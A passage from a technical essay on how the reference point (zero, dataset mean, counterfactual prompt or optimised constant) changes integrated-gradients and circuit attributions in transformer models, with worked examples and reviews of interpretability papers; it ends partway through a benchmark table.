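One defence of the zero baseline is that the shifted model is a different network, and hidden attributions depend on the implementation anyway. This argument works well for neurons that follow a ReLU. Shifting them would mean replacing ReLU with something like "ReLU minus 1", which nobody uses, so the activation function fixes where zero is. The argument is much weaker for outputs that include a bias. Suppose one coordinate of an MLP's output is 5, of which 3 is the bias, and the model's output depends on it linearly with a weight of 1. With a zero baseline, the coordinate scores 5 if we record the activation after the bias is added and 2 if we record it just before,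 even though the model is the same.

### Normalisation and the path from zero

A zero residual stream has a further problem, because transformers normalise the stream before they read it. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square. Leaving aside a learned weight for each coordinate, it returns

nᵢ(z) = zᵢ / √( ε + mean(z²) )

where mean(z²) is the average of the squared coordinates and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling z hardly changes the result. The path from 0 to z changes only the length of the vector, which RMSNorm nearly ignores, so almost nothing happens along most of the path.

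Take z = (3, 4) and ε = 10⁻⁵, and let the output be n₁. The squared coordinates average 12.5, so at position α

n₁(αz) = 3α / √( 10⁻⁵ + 12.5α² )

Along the path from zero activations (α = 0) to the actual activations (α = 1), the output ends at 0.849. It reaches half that value at α ≈ 0.0005 and 99.6% of it at α = 0.01. Fifty evenly spaced midpoint steps evaluate the gradient at α = 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, so they miss nearly all of the change. The resulting estimate recovers 1.7% of the total.

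Other placements do better or much worse:

| Placement of points | Number of points | Share of the total recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Even, end of each step | 50 | 0.2% |
| Even, middle of each step | 50 | 1.7% |
| Even, start of each step | 50 | 2,236% |
| Even, middle of each step | 1,000 | 98% |
| Gauss–Legendre | 50 | 108% |
| Crowded towards zero | 10 | 100.0% |

The rule that uses the start of each step evaluates the gradient at 0, where it is enormous, and applies that value to the first fiftieth of the path. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, Captum's default, places more points near both ends and comes close here, though partly by luck. If z is (30, 40) instead, the same 50 points recover only 6%.

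The placement in the last row works for any length of z. Let r be the root mean square of z, here about 3.54, and let U = arsinh(r/√ε), here 7.71. Choose evenly spaced values of u between 0 and U, and evaluate the gradient at

α = sinh(u) / sinh(U)

Each gradient then needs a weight of cosh(u)/sinh(U) times the spacing of the u values. As a function of u, the output follows the smooth curve tanh(u), which ten midpoints capture almost exactly. In a whole transformer, attention and the MLPs add further changes along the path, so ten points may not be enough, but the points still need to be denser near zero.

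Accurate integration fixes the total, but the scores of individual coordinates are still strange. In this example, the second coordinate's score is

A₂ = −24 · ∫₀¹ α² / (10⁻⁵ + 12.5α²)^{3/2} dα ≈ −3.65

Completeness requires the two scores to sum to the output, 0.85, so if the second coordinate gets −3.65, the first must get about 4.49. Setting the second coordinate to 0 only raises the output from 0.85 to 1.41, so its score greatly exaggerates its effect. The scores also depend on ε. Reducing ε to 10⁻⁶ changes the output by less than one part in a million but moves the scores to 5.12 and −4.27.

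This happens because the vector is tiny near the start of the path. A small change in one coordinate changes the vector's direction, and RMSNorm rescales the result to full size. The two coordinates get large credits of opposite sign, which keep growing as ε shrinks. These credits cancel when summed over a token's coordinates, so the token's total can be reasonable even when the credits for individual coordinates are not.

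In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda found that single gradients also do badly at estimating the effect of replacing a large activation, such as the residual stream, though they do fairly well for a small one, such as one head's output.

One way around the problem is to treat the denominator of RMSNorm as a constant. RelP, an alternative to integrated gradients that Arora and colleagues tested, does this when it computes gradients, and it simplifies the model's other nonlinear parts in a similar way. With a fixed denominator, n₁ is linear in z, and a single gradient gives scores of 0.85 and 0. The second coordinate's score therefore leaves out its effect of lowering n₁ through the denominator. On paired prompts, around 200 MLP neurons chosen by RelP were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. However, the references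 in those tests came from counterfactual prompts, so the results provide little evidence about paths that start at zero.

Zero is a safer baseline for the neurons of a single MLP layer. Setting them all to 0 leaves the embeddings and the outputs of the other layers in the residual stream, so the stream's length usually stays in its typical range and normalisation works normally.

### Moving one neuron at a time

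So far, all the units in the layer have moved together. Several papers print a formula in which a single neuron moves from 0 to its actual value while everything else in the layer stays as it is. As with activation interpolation of a single unit, the integral is then just the effect of ablating that neuron:

zⱼ · ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂zⱼ( z₁, …, αzⱼ, …, zₙ ) dα = g(z) − g(z with zⱼ = 0)

In the two-neuron model the scores are therefore (3, 3), although the joint total is only 3.

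These scores are valid measures of the effect of removing each neuron, but one forward pass per neuron gives them exactly, without integration. Gradients save time only when many neurons' activations change together, and that produces the joint scores, (1.5, 1.5), which are a different quantity.

The best-known example is *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, in which Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) tried to find the MLP neurons that express a particular fact. They gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is", with the answer masked, and attributed the probability of "Dublin" to the neurons at the masked position. Their formula defines the probability as a function of one neuron's value and moves that value from 0 to its original level in 20 steps. Taken literally, each score is the drop in probability when one neuron is set to 0.

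The reported running time suggests that the experiments moved all the neurons in a layer together, rather than one at a time as in the formula. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts. BERT-base has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so moving them one at a time would take 36,864 × 20 × 9, or about 6.6 million gradient evaluations, which is half a million per second. Moving each layer as a whole takes 12 × 20 × 9 = 2,160 evaluations, which is plausible. The estimate given in an open-source replication, *knowledge neurons*, is about a day for the full dataset of some 250,000 prompts, which also fits only the joint version. If this inference is right, the published scores are shares of a layer's joint total.

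It is also unclear whether the paper's neuron activations are taken before or after GELU. They were probably recorded before it, because the paper lists averages as low as −0.59 for some prompts, and GELU never returns less than about −0.17. The choice doesn't affect the exact score for a one-neuron path, since GELU(0) is 0 and the endpoints match, but it does matter for a joint path, because scaling GELU's inputs traces a different curve from scaling its outputs.

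The method keeps only neurons that score highly across most of the prompts for a fact, which left about four per fact. Setting these neurons to 0 lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. The same changes to neurons chosen by activation alone moved it by less than 2%. Two facts from different relations shared an average of only 0.09 neurons selected by the method, compared with 1.92 chosen by activation, which suggests that the zero baseline doesn't mostly pick out neurons that are active whatever the prompt. A zero baseline also suits this experiment because suppressing a neuron means setting it to 0.

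The same ambiguity appears in more recent work. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) try to improve models at multiple-choice questions by removing influential neurons that they suspect of exploiting shortcuts. The paper mentions a zero vector only as an example of a baseline input in the general definition of integrated gradients. Its formula for neurons scales what the paper calls a single neuron's weight from 0 to its original value.

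It isn't clear what that weight is. A neuron in the layer they use has thousands of incoming weights, but the method gives it one score, so the weight in the formula may actually be the neuron's activation. If only one neuron changes at a time, the endpoint is the same either way, because scaling all its incoming weights to 0 also sets its activation to 0. But the running time again suggests a joint path, since scoring 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B took 4.68 seconds per example, far too fast to change them one by one.

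Ali and colleagues scored neurons on ten examples, then searched for the layer and the proportion of top-scoring neurons whose removal gave the best accuracy on the same examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, from 75.2% to 82.4%. Removing random neurons didn't change accuracy. Zero is a natural reference here, as it was for Dai and colleagues, because pruning a neuron sets it to 0. But the experiments compare high-scoring neurons only with random ones, so they don't show that using a mean or propagated baseline would have led to a worse choice of neurons.

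### References with and without paired prompts

For a pair of prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", Marks and colleagues set each feature's reference to its value on the other prompt. For a single input, they set it to 0. In both cases they take ten points along the line, starting at the reference itself. The printed formula omits the division by ten. This rule would overshoot badly at the normalisation step if the line started at a zero residual vector, but setting the features to zero leaves at least the constant vector d in place.

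Marks and colleagues want to estimate the effect of changing one feature alone. They compute many of these estimates in parallel, for features that don't feed into one another. If the features of a layer move together, the estimates are shares of a joint effect, which can differ from the individual effects when features interact. In the two-neuron model, for example, the share is 1.5 and the individual effect is 3. On 30 prompts, they found that their estimates matched the exact effects well, so interactions of this kind were apparently not a serious problem there. Integration helped most in the first MLP and the early residual stream.

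Marks and colleagues used the zero reference in an automatic search for circuits behind thousands of model behaviours, and on a classifier that had to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the classifier's training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it learned to rely on gender. They found the 67 features with the largest effects, measured from zero, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Setting those 55 to 0 raised the classifier's accuracy on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5% and reduced how often its answers matched gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

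For comparison, they removed 55 neurons chosen with the help of the balanced data, which raised accuracy only to 75.5%. Part of the gap between the feature and neuron results could come from the replacement values, since the features were set to 0 and the neurons to their average activations.

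## Averaged activations as the reference

In that comparison, each removed neuron was set to its average activation instead of 0. With this reference, integrated gradients attributes to each unit the change in output due to its departure from its average. If the output depends linearly on the layer, with weight wⱼ for unit j, that unit's score is wⱼ(zⱼ − b̄ⱼ), where b̄ⱼ is its average activation, so the part of its value that matches the average gets no credit.

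### Four averages under one name

What counts as usual depends on which activations go into the average. Papers use the word "mean" for at least four choices:

- A dataset mean pools every token position of many texts into one vector.
- A per-position mean averages the first tokens of all the texts, then the second tokens, and so on.
- A sequence mean averages over the tokens of the prompt under study, as IG-Lens does.
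- A counterfactual mean averages over prompts that keep the original wording except for the part that matters to the task, such as the names in a sentence about who gave what to whom.

Suppose that a unit has an activation of 11 at "keys" in "The keys on the cabinet", and that this number is a sum of four parts. The unit has 5 at every token of every text, 3 because this is the second position, 2 because of the topic, and 1 because the word is plural. Suppose also that the last three parts average to zero over different positions, topics and words. With a weight of 1 on the output, the credit is:

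| Average over | Reference | Credit | What the credit still includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 5 | 6 | Position, topic, plural |
| Each position separately | 8 | 3 | Topic, plural |
| Tokens of this text | 7 | 4 | Position, plural |
| Singular and plural versions of this text | 10 | 1 | Plural |

A per-position mean works best when all the prompts follow one template. In ordinary text the seventh token could be anything, so the mean at the seventh position is close to the dataset mean. The first position is an exception if every text opens with the same start marker and the model processes text left to right. The marker's activations are then identical in every text, so they equal the per-position mean and the marker gets zero attribution. With a dataset mean as the baseline, the marker can get a large attribution, because many models have unusually large activations at the first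 position.

When the baseline is the sequence mean, each unit's differences from it add up to zero over the prompt, so the method can only credit tokens for how they differ from one another. If every vector in a French text encodes that the text is French, that information gets no credit, even if it is the main reason the next word is also French.

These choices can affect which circuit a researcher finds. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) includes three comparisons of references for EAP-IG (inputs), the hybrid score. In one, the circuit error was 0.41 with a per-position mean, 0.19 with a plain mean and 0.20 with counterfactual activations. In another, the errors were 0.82, 0.72 and 0.69, in the same order, and in the third they were almost equal. Circuits with similar errors can still differ. In the first comparison, the plain mean gave a circuit of size 28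 and counterfactual activations gave one of size 16.

### Averaging the references or the scores

A researcher who has many reference activations can average them into a mean baseline and run the method once. The alternative is to run the method from each reference separately and average the scores. People describe both as averaging over baselines, but the totals differ:

Mean baseline: Σⱼ Aⱼ = g(h(x)) − g(b̄)

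Averaged attributions: Σⱼ Aⱼ = g(h(x)) − average of g(b)

The second line follows from writing out completeness for each reference and taking the average.

In the two-neuron model, the references (0, −1) and (4, 1) average to the mean baseline (2, 0) from before. The lower network produces neither reference, so we assume a researcher feeds them directly to the upper network. The actual activations are still (3, 1).

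| Reference | Output from it | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (4, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Averaged attributions | 2 (average) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Mean baseline, (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

Neuron 1's attribution changes sign when the mean replaces the two separate baselines. From (4, 1), neuron 1 falls from 4 to 3, which lowers the output by 1. From (0, −1), it rises from 0 to 3, but neuron 2 averages zero along that line, so the rise has no net effect. From the mean baseline, neuron 1 rises from 2 to 3 and gets positive credit.

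For a product of two activations, neuron 1's score from a reference b is (z₁ − b₁)(z₂ + b₂)/2. Averaging this over the references gives the mean-baseline score minus half the covariance of b₁ and b₂, and the same holds for neuron 2. Here the covariance is 2, so each neuron's averaged score is 1 lower than its mean-baseline score.

A mean baseline therefore discards information about how neurons vary together. The inputs t ≈ −0.21 and t ≈ 1.21 give the activations (0.59, 0) and (3.41, 0), which also average to (2, 0). Neuron 2 is 0 in both, so the covariance is 0, and the averaged attributions are (0.5, 2.5), the same as those from the mean baseline. Averaging the attributions and using the mean baseline always give the same result if the upper network is linear apart from a constant.

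Averaging attributions also avoids the problem that a mean baseline can give different totals at different layers. If the references are the activations for a set of inputs x′, the total at every cut is F(x) minus the average of F(x′). In the earlier ReLU example, the mean baseline gave a total of 2 before the ReLU and 1.5 after it, while averaged attributions give 1.5 in both places.

Separate runs from each reference can also give credit to a unit whose value equals the average of the references. Suppose a unit's value z is 3, the references are 2 and 4, and the output is max(z − 3, 0). The mean baseline is 3, so the unit gets zero attribution. Separate runs give 0 from the reference of 2 and −1 from the reference of 4, for an average of −0.5. If the output were linear, the two runs would cancel and both methods would give zero.

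### Expected gradients

The best-known form of averaged attributions is expected gradients, which *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced for inputs, with training examples as the baselines. At a hidden layer the formula becomes

EGⱼ = E[ (zⱼ − bⱼ) · ∂g/∂zⱼ( b + α(z − b) ) ]

where the expectation runs over both the reference b and the position α on the line. To estimate it, draw a reference at random, draw α uniformly between 0 and 1, compute the product in the brackets, and average over many draws. Each draw takes one gradient. With 200 references this takes 200 gradients, whereas 50 steps from each reference would take 10,000.

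Sampling adds noise to the total. For the references (0, −1) and (4, 1), the total from a single draw has a standard deviation of about 3.2 around the correct value of 1, so an average of 100 draws is typically off by about 0.3. (Taking one midpoint on each of the two lines happens to be exact here, because the gradients change at a constant rate.) A nonzero convergence delta may therefore be only noise, which falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws. Estimating the average output over the references from a small sample adds a separate error.

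Lundstrom and colleagues worked out which axioms still hold when a distribution replaces a single baseline. Implementation invariance, linearity and the dummy axiom carry over. Completeness takes the form above, with the average output at the baselines in place of F(x′). Sensitivity becomes weaker. If the baselines differ from the input in only one feature, that feature must get a nonzero score only when the average output at the baselines differs from the output at the input. Non-decreasing positivity now applies only if the output never decreases on the way from any of the baselines to the input. The score of −0.5 for neuron 1 therefore doesn't violate it, because the output falls from 4 to 3 on the way from (4, 1).

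Distributional integrated gradients satisfies these axioms for every distribution, so the choice of distribution, like the choice of x′, needs some other justification. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which concerns medical models, computes expected gradients over 50 random training samples and over counterfactuals generated for the input. The random samples can differ from the input in every respect, while the counterfactuals are meant to keep its meaning mostly the same.

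*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes a normal distribution centred on the input itself as a common choice of reference. At a hidden layer, the mean of such references is the actual activation, so using the mean as the baseline would give every unit an attribution of zero. Attributions averaged over the individual references need not be zero, but they depend on the output's behaviour near the actual activation. For example, if the output is z² for a single unit and the noise has variance σ², the average score is −σ² whatever the value of z. This score reflects the curvature of the output near z and tells us little about what the unit contributed. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* also found that the circuits it recovered from GPT-2 small changed with the noise amplitude.

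### What an average represents

The main argument for averaging is that nobody has to justify choosing one arbitrary input. Most readers can understand a comparison with a typical activation, and computing the average doesn't require paired prompts. *A General Taylor Framework* similarly argues that averaging attributions makes one baseline less likely to dominate the result. Unlike a zero baseline, a mean baseline also shifts when the activations are shifted.

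The average of many activations may be a state the model never reaches. Suppose a layer's activation is (3, 4) for half the inputs and (3, −4) for the other half. The mean is (3, 0), which is shorter than either vector because the second coordinates cancel. RMSNorm then scales it back up, so the first coordinate becomes 1.41 for the mean but only about 0.85 for both real vectors. Later layers therefore receive a stronger signal along the first coordinate than any input produces.

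MLP neurons have a related problem. A neuron that is 5 at one token in a hundred and 0 elsewhere has a mean of 0.05. In a layer of such neurons, the mean baseline has thousands of them slightly active at once, and every neuron that is off gets a small positive or negative attribution for being off. Averaging attributions instead of activations has the advantage of starting from activations the model does produce, but the straight lines from them can still pass through unusual states.

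The result also depends on what is in the dataset. Keep the references (0, −1) and (4, 1), but change how often each one occurs:

| Share of (4, 1) | Scores, mean baseline | Total | Averaged attributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | (0.5, 3) | 3.5 | (−0.25, 2.25) | 2 |
| 50% | (0.5, 2.5) | 3 | (−0.5, 1.5) | 1 |
| 75% | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | (−0.75, 0.75) | 0 |

Dependence on the dataset is reasonable if the dataset is the intended comparison, but harder to justify if it is whatever text was available. Averaging the attributions from separate references makes this dependence easy to inspect, because a researcher can keep the scores for each reference and reweight them without running the model again.

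### The constant that minimises the loss

Li and Janson propose another way to pick a single value, called optimal ablation. They observe that replacing an activation can hurt a model's performance in two ways. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers need. Spoofing inserts wrong information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of activations unlike any in training. They want to measure the effect of deletion with as little spoofing as possible. Using the mean does not guarantee this, as the (3, 0) example suggests.

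Their solution is to fix the component at the constant that does the least harm on average:

a* = argminₐ E[ L( M(X; a), M(X) ) ]

M(X) is the model's normal output, M(X; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. There is no formula for a*, so the search for it starts at the mean activation and proceeds by gradient descent.

No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than a*. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average over the constants it might draw, and an average can't be lower than its smallest value. Zeros, means and activations from random other prompts all ignore the input, so a* does at least as well as any of them. Since a* also reveals nothing about the input, Li and Janson attribute all of the other methods' excess loss to spoofing.

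The ReLU example shows how a* can differ from the mean. The unit is −1 or 3 with equal probability, so the output is 0 or 3. Under squared error, the best constant is 1.5, with a loss of 2.25, compared with 2.5 for the mean, which is 1, and 4.5 for zero. If no nonlinearity followed, the best constant under squared error would be the mean.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model must identify who receives an object. They ablated attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time and measured the increase in loss. For the median component, the table gives the increase under optimal ablation as a percentage of the increase under each method. It also shows how closely each method's ranking of components matches the ranking from counterfactual prompts.

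| Replacement | Optimal increase as a share of this one | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random other prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Optimal ablation was guaranteed to give a lower loss than zeros or means, so the informative result is the size of the gap. If Li and Janson are right about spoofing, about two thirds of the damage that mean ablation does to the median component doesn't come from lost information. For circuits of 1,000 edges on the same task, replacing everything outside the circuit with optimal constants gave a loss 62% lower than using means and 32% lower than using counterfactual activations. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual activations, because they depend on the input.

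A researcher might use a* as the reference for integrated gradients. If they choose a* for a whole cut to minimize squared error on a single output, g(a*) equals the average output, provided that some constant produces that average. The attributions then have the same total as attributions averaged over several references, but the researcher integrates from only one.

Many constants may do equally well. With the references (0, −1) and (4, 1), the average output is 2, and both (2, 1) and (1, 2) produce it. Layer integrated gradients gives (1, 0) from the constant (2, 1) and (3, −2) from (1, 2). Matching the probabilities of all possible next tokens would narrow the choice, but loss depends only on the output, so a low loss may not single out one sensible way to divide the credit. Constants that are best for each component separately may also do badly together, so Li and Janson train the constants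 along with the circuit in their circuit experiments.

### Averages in a circuit benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, put means and optimal constants into edge attribution patching and compared them with counterfactual activations. Their optimal constants are a cheaper version, which they learned once on the task data. The benchmark keeps the top-scoring edges at a range of circuit sizes and measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, with 0 as the ideal. They ran all three references in these cases:

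| Task and model | Mean | Optimal | Counterfactual | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

Counterfactual activations score best in every row, but the test favours them. Mueller and colleagues evaluate a circuit by replacing everything outside it with counterfactual activations, and they note that this makes the result expected. They also tested a small model that they had trained to contain a known circuit, where they could check the scores against the true edges without replacing any activations. There the mean scored 0.78, the optimal constants 0.77 and the counterfactual activations 0.73 (higher is better). One small model is limited evidence, but it suggests that the large gap for GPT-2 small comes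 partly from the evaluation.

The benchmark cannot distinguish a mean baseline from averaged attributions. Edge attribution patching takes its single gradient on the original prompt, independently of the reference, so averaging the references gives the same scores as averaging the attributions. The two approaches could give different results only in a method that takes gradients along the path from the reference.

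### The average token of a reasoning chain

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (April 2026), Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues used a sequence mean as the baseline for integrated gradients, although at the input embeddings. They looked for the steps, roughly sentences, that a model needs to reach its answer to a mathematics problem. They scored each step's influence on later ones and removed steps starting with the least influential, so a better ranking should leave fewer steps. They removed steps only as long as the model still answered correctly in at least four of five samples and the remaining text stayed plausible to the model.

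Nikankin and colleagues use plain gradients in their main experiments. In an appendix, they also tried gradient times input and integrated gradients, with five integration steps and the average of all tokens in the chain as the baseline for integrated gradients. Before removing any reasoning steps, they cut each chain at the first point where the model could already answer correctly. They report the core, the steps left after removal, as a share of this shortened chain. For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distilled model on MATH-500, the core was 27.8% with plain gradients, 29.2% with gradient times input, 26.1% with integrated gradients and 30.0% with random removal. They concluded that the improvement was too small to justify the extra computation.

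Even that improvement is uncertain. Only 121 problems passed the filters for this model, and the core sizes have a reported spread of about 14 points. If that spread is the standard deviation across problems, each average has a standard error of about 1.3 points, compared with a gap of 1.7 points between integrated and plain gradients.

The comparison provides very little evidence about the baseline. Plain gradients have no baseline, and gradient times input amounts to one gradient step from zero, so moving to integrated gradients changes both the reference and the integration. Five integration steps may also be too few for a path that starts at an average token, which is much further from the text than a counterfactual prompt. The procedure uses the scores only to select and order steps, so it would not reveal an error in their total. A test of the baseline would hold the number of integration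 steps fixed and replace the average token with zeros, or with the average over many chains.

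## How the reference changes credit among tokens and neurons

Some effects of the reference on token credit can be worked out without an experiment from the direction in which information moves. In a causal transformer, the usual kind for generating text, attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones. Suppose the prompt is "The keys on the cabinet" and the counterfactual prompt is "The key on the cabinet". The prompts differ only after "The", so every block returns the same vector for "The" in both runs, and a propagated baseline gives it exactly zero credit at every layer. Conductance also gives it zero credit, because the activations at "The" stay constant as the input is interpolated from "key" to "keys".

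This provides a way to test an implementation. If any token before the first changed one gets a nonzero score, something is wrong. For example, the software may have padded the shorter prompt on the left and shifted its words. The guarantee doesn't apply to BERT, which uses attention in both directions, or to zero or mean baselines, which can give "The" a lot of credit.

After the last attention layer, only the final position affects the output, so all the credit there goes to its token, "cabinet", whichever reference is used.

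Suppose, as before, that the logit difference between "are" and "is" changes by 6 from one prompt to the other. At the embeddings, "keys" gets the whole 6, since no other word differs. After the last attention layer, "cabinet" gets the whole 6. In the layers between, the four positions from "keys" onwards share it in proportions that depend on where the model has moved the information.

The word "cabinet" is the same in both prompts, so it can't have caused the switch from "is" to "are". The activations at "cabinet" get credit because attention has brought information about "keys" there. With a one-word counterfactual as the baseline, we can be sure of this because only the changed word could have made the activations differ. With a zero baseline, the credit at "cabinet" also covers the word itself, its position in the sentence and whatever else attention has gathered, and layer integrated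 gradients can't separate these contributions. Conductance can separate them because it gives a score for each pair of input feature and hidden unit.

Arora and colleagues measured this in Llama 3.1 8B. One of their templates uses the prompt "The secretaries near the cars", for which the correct verb is "have", and a counterfactual prompt that makes the first noun singular. (Their table of examples prints "secretaries" in both prompts, which must be a misprint, because identical prompts would give every neuron a score of zero.) The two highest-scoring neurons at "secretaries" have scores of 0.151 and 0.112. At "cars", which is the same in both prompts, the highest score is 0.516, and more than a dozen neurons score above 0.151.

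The features these neurons respond to fit the same account. At "secretaries" and "near", the neurons are mostly in the middle layers and encode whether the noun is plural. At "cars", the top neurons are in the last few layers and relate to the upcoming verb. One of them, in layer 29, fires before forms of "be" in several languages. A neuron in layer 19 that responds to plural subjects appears at three positions, with scores of 0.151 at "secretaries", 0.037 at "near" and 0.091 at "cars". Someone who saw only the token totals might conclude that the model relied on the wrong noun.

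### A first token that absorbs attention

The reference can also change the sign of a token's credit. Suppose an attention head puts a weight of 0.9 on the first token, whose value is 1, and a weight of 0.1 on a content word, whose value is 5. Its output is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 5 = 1.4. If the weights are fixed, the output is linear in the two values, so each token's credit is its weight times the distance between its value and the reference:

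| Reference values | Output from them | First token | Content word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, (0, 0) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Propagated, (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean, (2, 2) | 2 | −0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

The first token contributes the most in the first row and nothing in the second, and it lowers the output in the third. Percentages are misleading for the third row because dividing by the total of −0.6 reverses both signs, giving the first token 150% and the content word −50%.

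Fixed weights are a fair assumption when the method attributes to the value vectors alone, or when it treats the attention pattern as a constant, as RelP does. In the residual stream, the same activations also supply the keys, the vectors that determine how much attention each token attracts. Suppose that the first token's key is the only reason for the 9-to-1 preference, and let it grow from zero along with the values, while the query stays fixed. The first token's weight at position α on the path is then

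1 / (1 + 9^(−α))

The attention weight on the first token rises from 0.5 to 0.9, with an average of 0.73. Through the values alone, the first token gets 0.73 and the content word gets 5 · 0.27, or about 1.34. The first token's key gets −0.67, because it draws attention away from the larger value. This reduces the first token's total credit to 0.06, compared with 0.9 before, even though the reference is still zero and the credits still sum to 1.4. The propagated baseline still gives (0, 0.4), since the first token doesn't change.

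Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found such a head, known as an attention sink, in Llama 3.2 3B. It directs 7.9 times more attention to the start-of-text marker than to the body of the prompt. The head was one of only 17 components shared by the circuits for six tasks, and 14 of the 17 were MLP blocks. The study's references came from counterfactual prompts, so the head's activations at the marker itself should have scored zero. It presumably entered the circuits through its output at later positions.

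But they measured attention, not the credit that the marker would get under different references, so what follows is inference. A large attention weight doesn't imply a large credit. If a head outputs almost nothing by attending to the first token, that token's value must be small. If the value is 0.01 instead of 1 and the weights are fixed, a zero baseline gives the token 0.009, while the mean baseline of 2 gives it −1.79. The mean baseline then gives the largest score in the example, by magnitude, to a token that adds almost nothing to the head's output.

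Many models have very large activations at the first position, far from both zero and the dataset mean. The credit for this position depends on the product of that distance and the gradient. Normalisation removes most of a vector's length before the next layer, which makes the gradient correspondingly small, so the credit can't be predicted from the size of the activation alone. If the reference is a counterfactual prompt with the same opening, the distance is zero and the first position gets no credit.

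### Neurons for subject–verb agreement

For neurons, the fullest evidence comes from the same experiments on verb agreement. Arora and colleagues used four sentence templates, with 300 pairs of prompts to score the neurons and 40 held-out pairs to test them. The output was the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. They averaged each neuron's scores over the training pairs, treating a neuron at different token positions as separate units, and kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit.

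Arora and colleagues then ran two tests. The first measures faithfulness, the share of the logit difference that remains when everything outside the circuit is set to its mean activation, which should be near 1. The second sets the circuit to its mean activations instead, and the remaining share should be near 0. They call this second measure "completeness", but it is unrelated to whether attributions sum to the difference in output between the input and the baseline.

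With counterfactual references, RelP needed about 200 neurons for high faithfulness, and those neurons also did well on the reverse test. Integrated gradients needed more neurons than RelP for the same result, and more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. RelP also improved circuits made of MLP outputs and of residual stream coordinates, but not those made of autoencoder features in the residual stream. The pattern for integrated gradients held in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, where circuits made of MLP neurons were again far sparser than those made of MLP outputs.

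The second round measured scores from zero instead of from counterfactual references, and kept the model, the templates and the tests the same. MLP neurons still gave the smallest circuits, and RelP still beat integrated gradients. Both findings also held when the tests replaced activations with zeros instead of means, so the case for MLP neurons as units doesn't depend on one choice of reference. But each round compared only units with each other and scoring methods with each other, so we can't tell how many of the 200 neurons chosen from counterfactual references would also have been chosen from zero. The two lists probably differ, because a neuron that is equally active for singular and plural subjects scores zero in the first round but could score high in the second.

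RelP fits a zero baseline better than a propagated one. The MLPs in Llama multiply two numbers, and a plain gradient times activation counts that product twice, so RelP halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies. In the two-neuron model, gradient times activation gives (3, 3), and halving gives (1.5, 1.5), the same as layer integrated gradients from a zero baseline. Arora and colleagues prove completeness for this procedure, but only for a zero baseline, because the proof multiplies the gradient by the whole activation. From the propagated baseline (1, 1), the halved gradients give (1, 0), which adds up to 1, although the output changes by 2. In Arora and colleagues' paired experiments, RelP's scores therefore need not add up to the change in the logit difference, which does no harm if the scores only have to rank neurons.

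Their case studies rely on the zero reference more directly. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the five most likely tokens. This threshold makes sense only if the scores add up to the logits themselves, as they do with a zero reference in a model without biases. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons after they excluded 12 by hand. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's answer for five of the six groups. Reducing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of their 50 questions.

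The paper also scores the connections between neurons. A connection's score is the earlier neuron's contribution to the later one, divided by the later neuron's activation and multiplied by the later neuron's own score. Dividing by the full activation again means using a reference of zero. With another reference b, the divisor would have to be the later neuron's activation minus b, or the scores of the connections into a neuron would no longer add up to that neuron's score. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, RelP needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. The paper calls this 10% of the candidates, but it counts up to 500,000 candidates, which makes the share closer to 20%.

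### Mean and counterfactual references in Llama

The MIB benchmark results for Llama 3.1, which Arora and colleagues reproduce and extend with RelP, compare two references more directly. The units are connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, so the comparison is coarser than one between neurons. The first two rows use the same method, edge attribution patching with one gradient, and differ only in the reference. The numbers are circuit errors, as in the earlier table from this benchmark, so lower is better.

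| Method and reference | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient, mean | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
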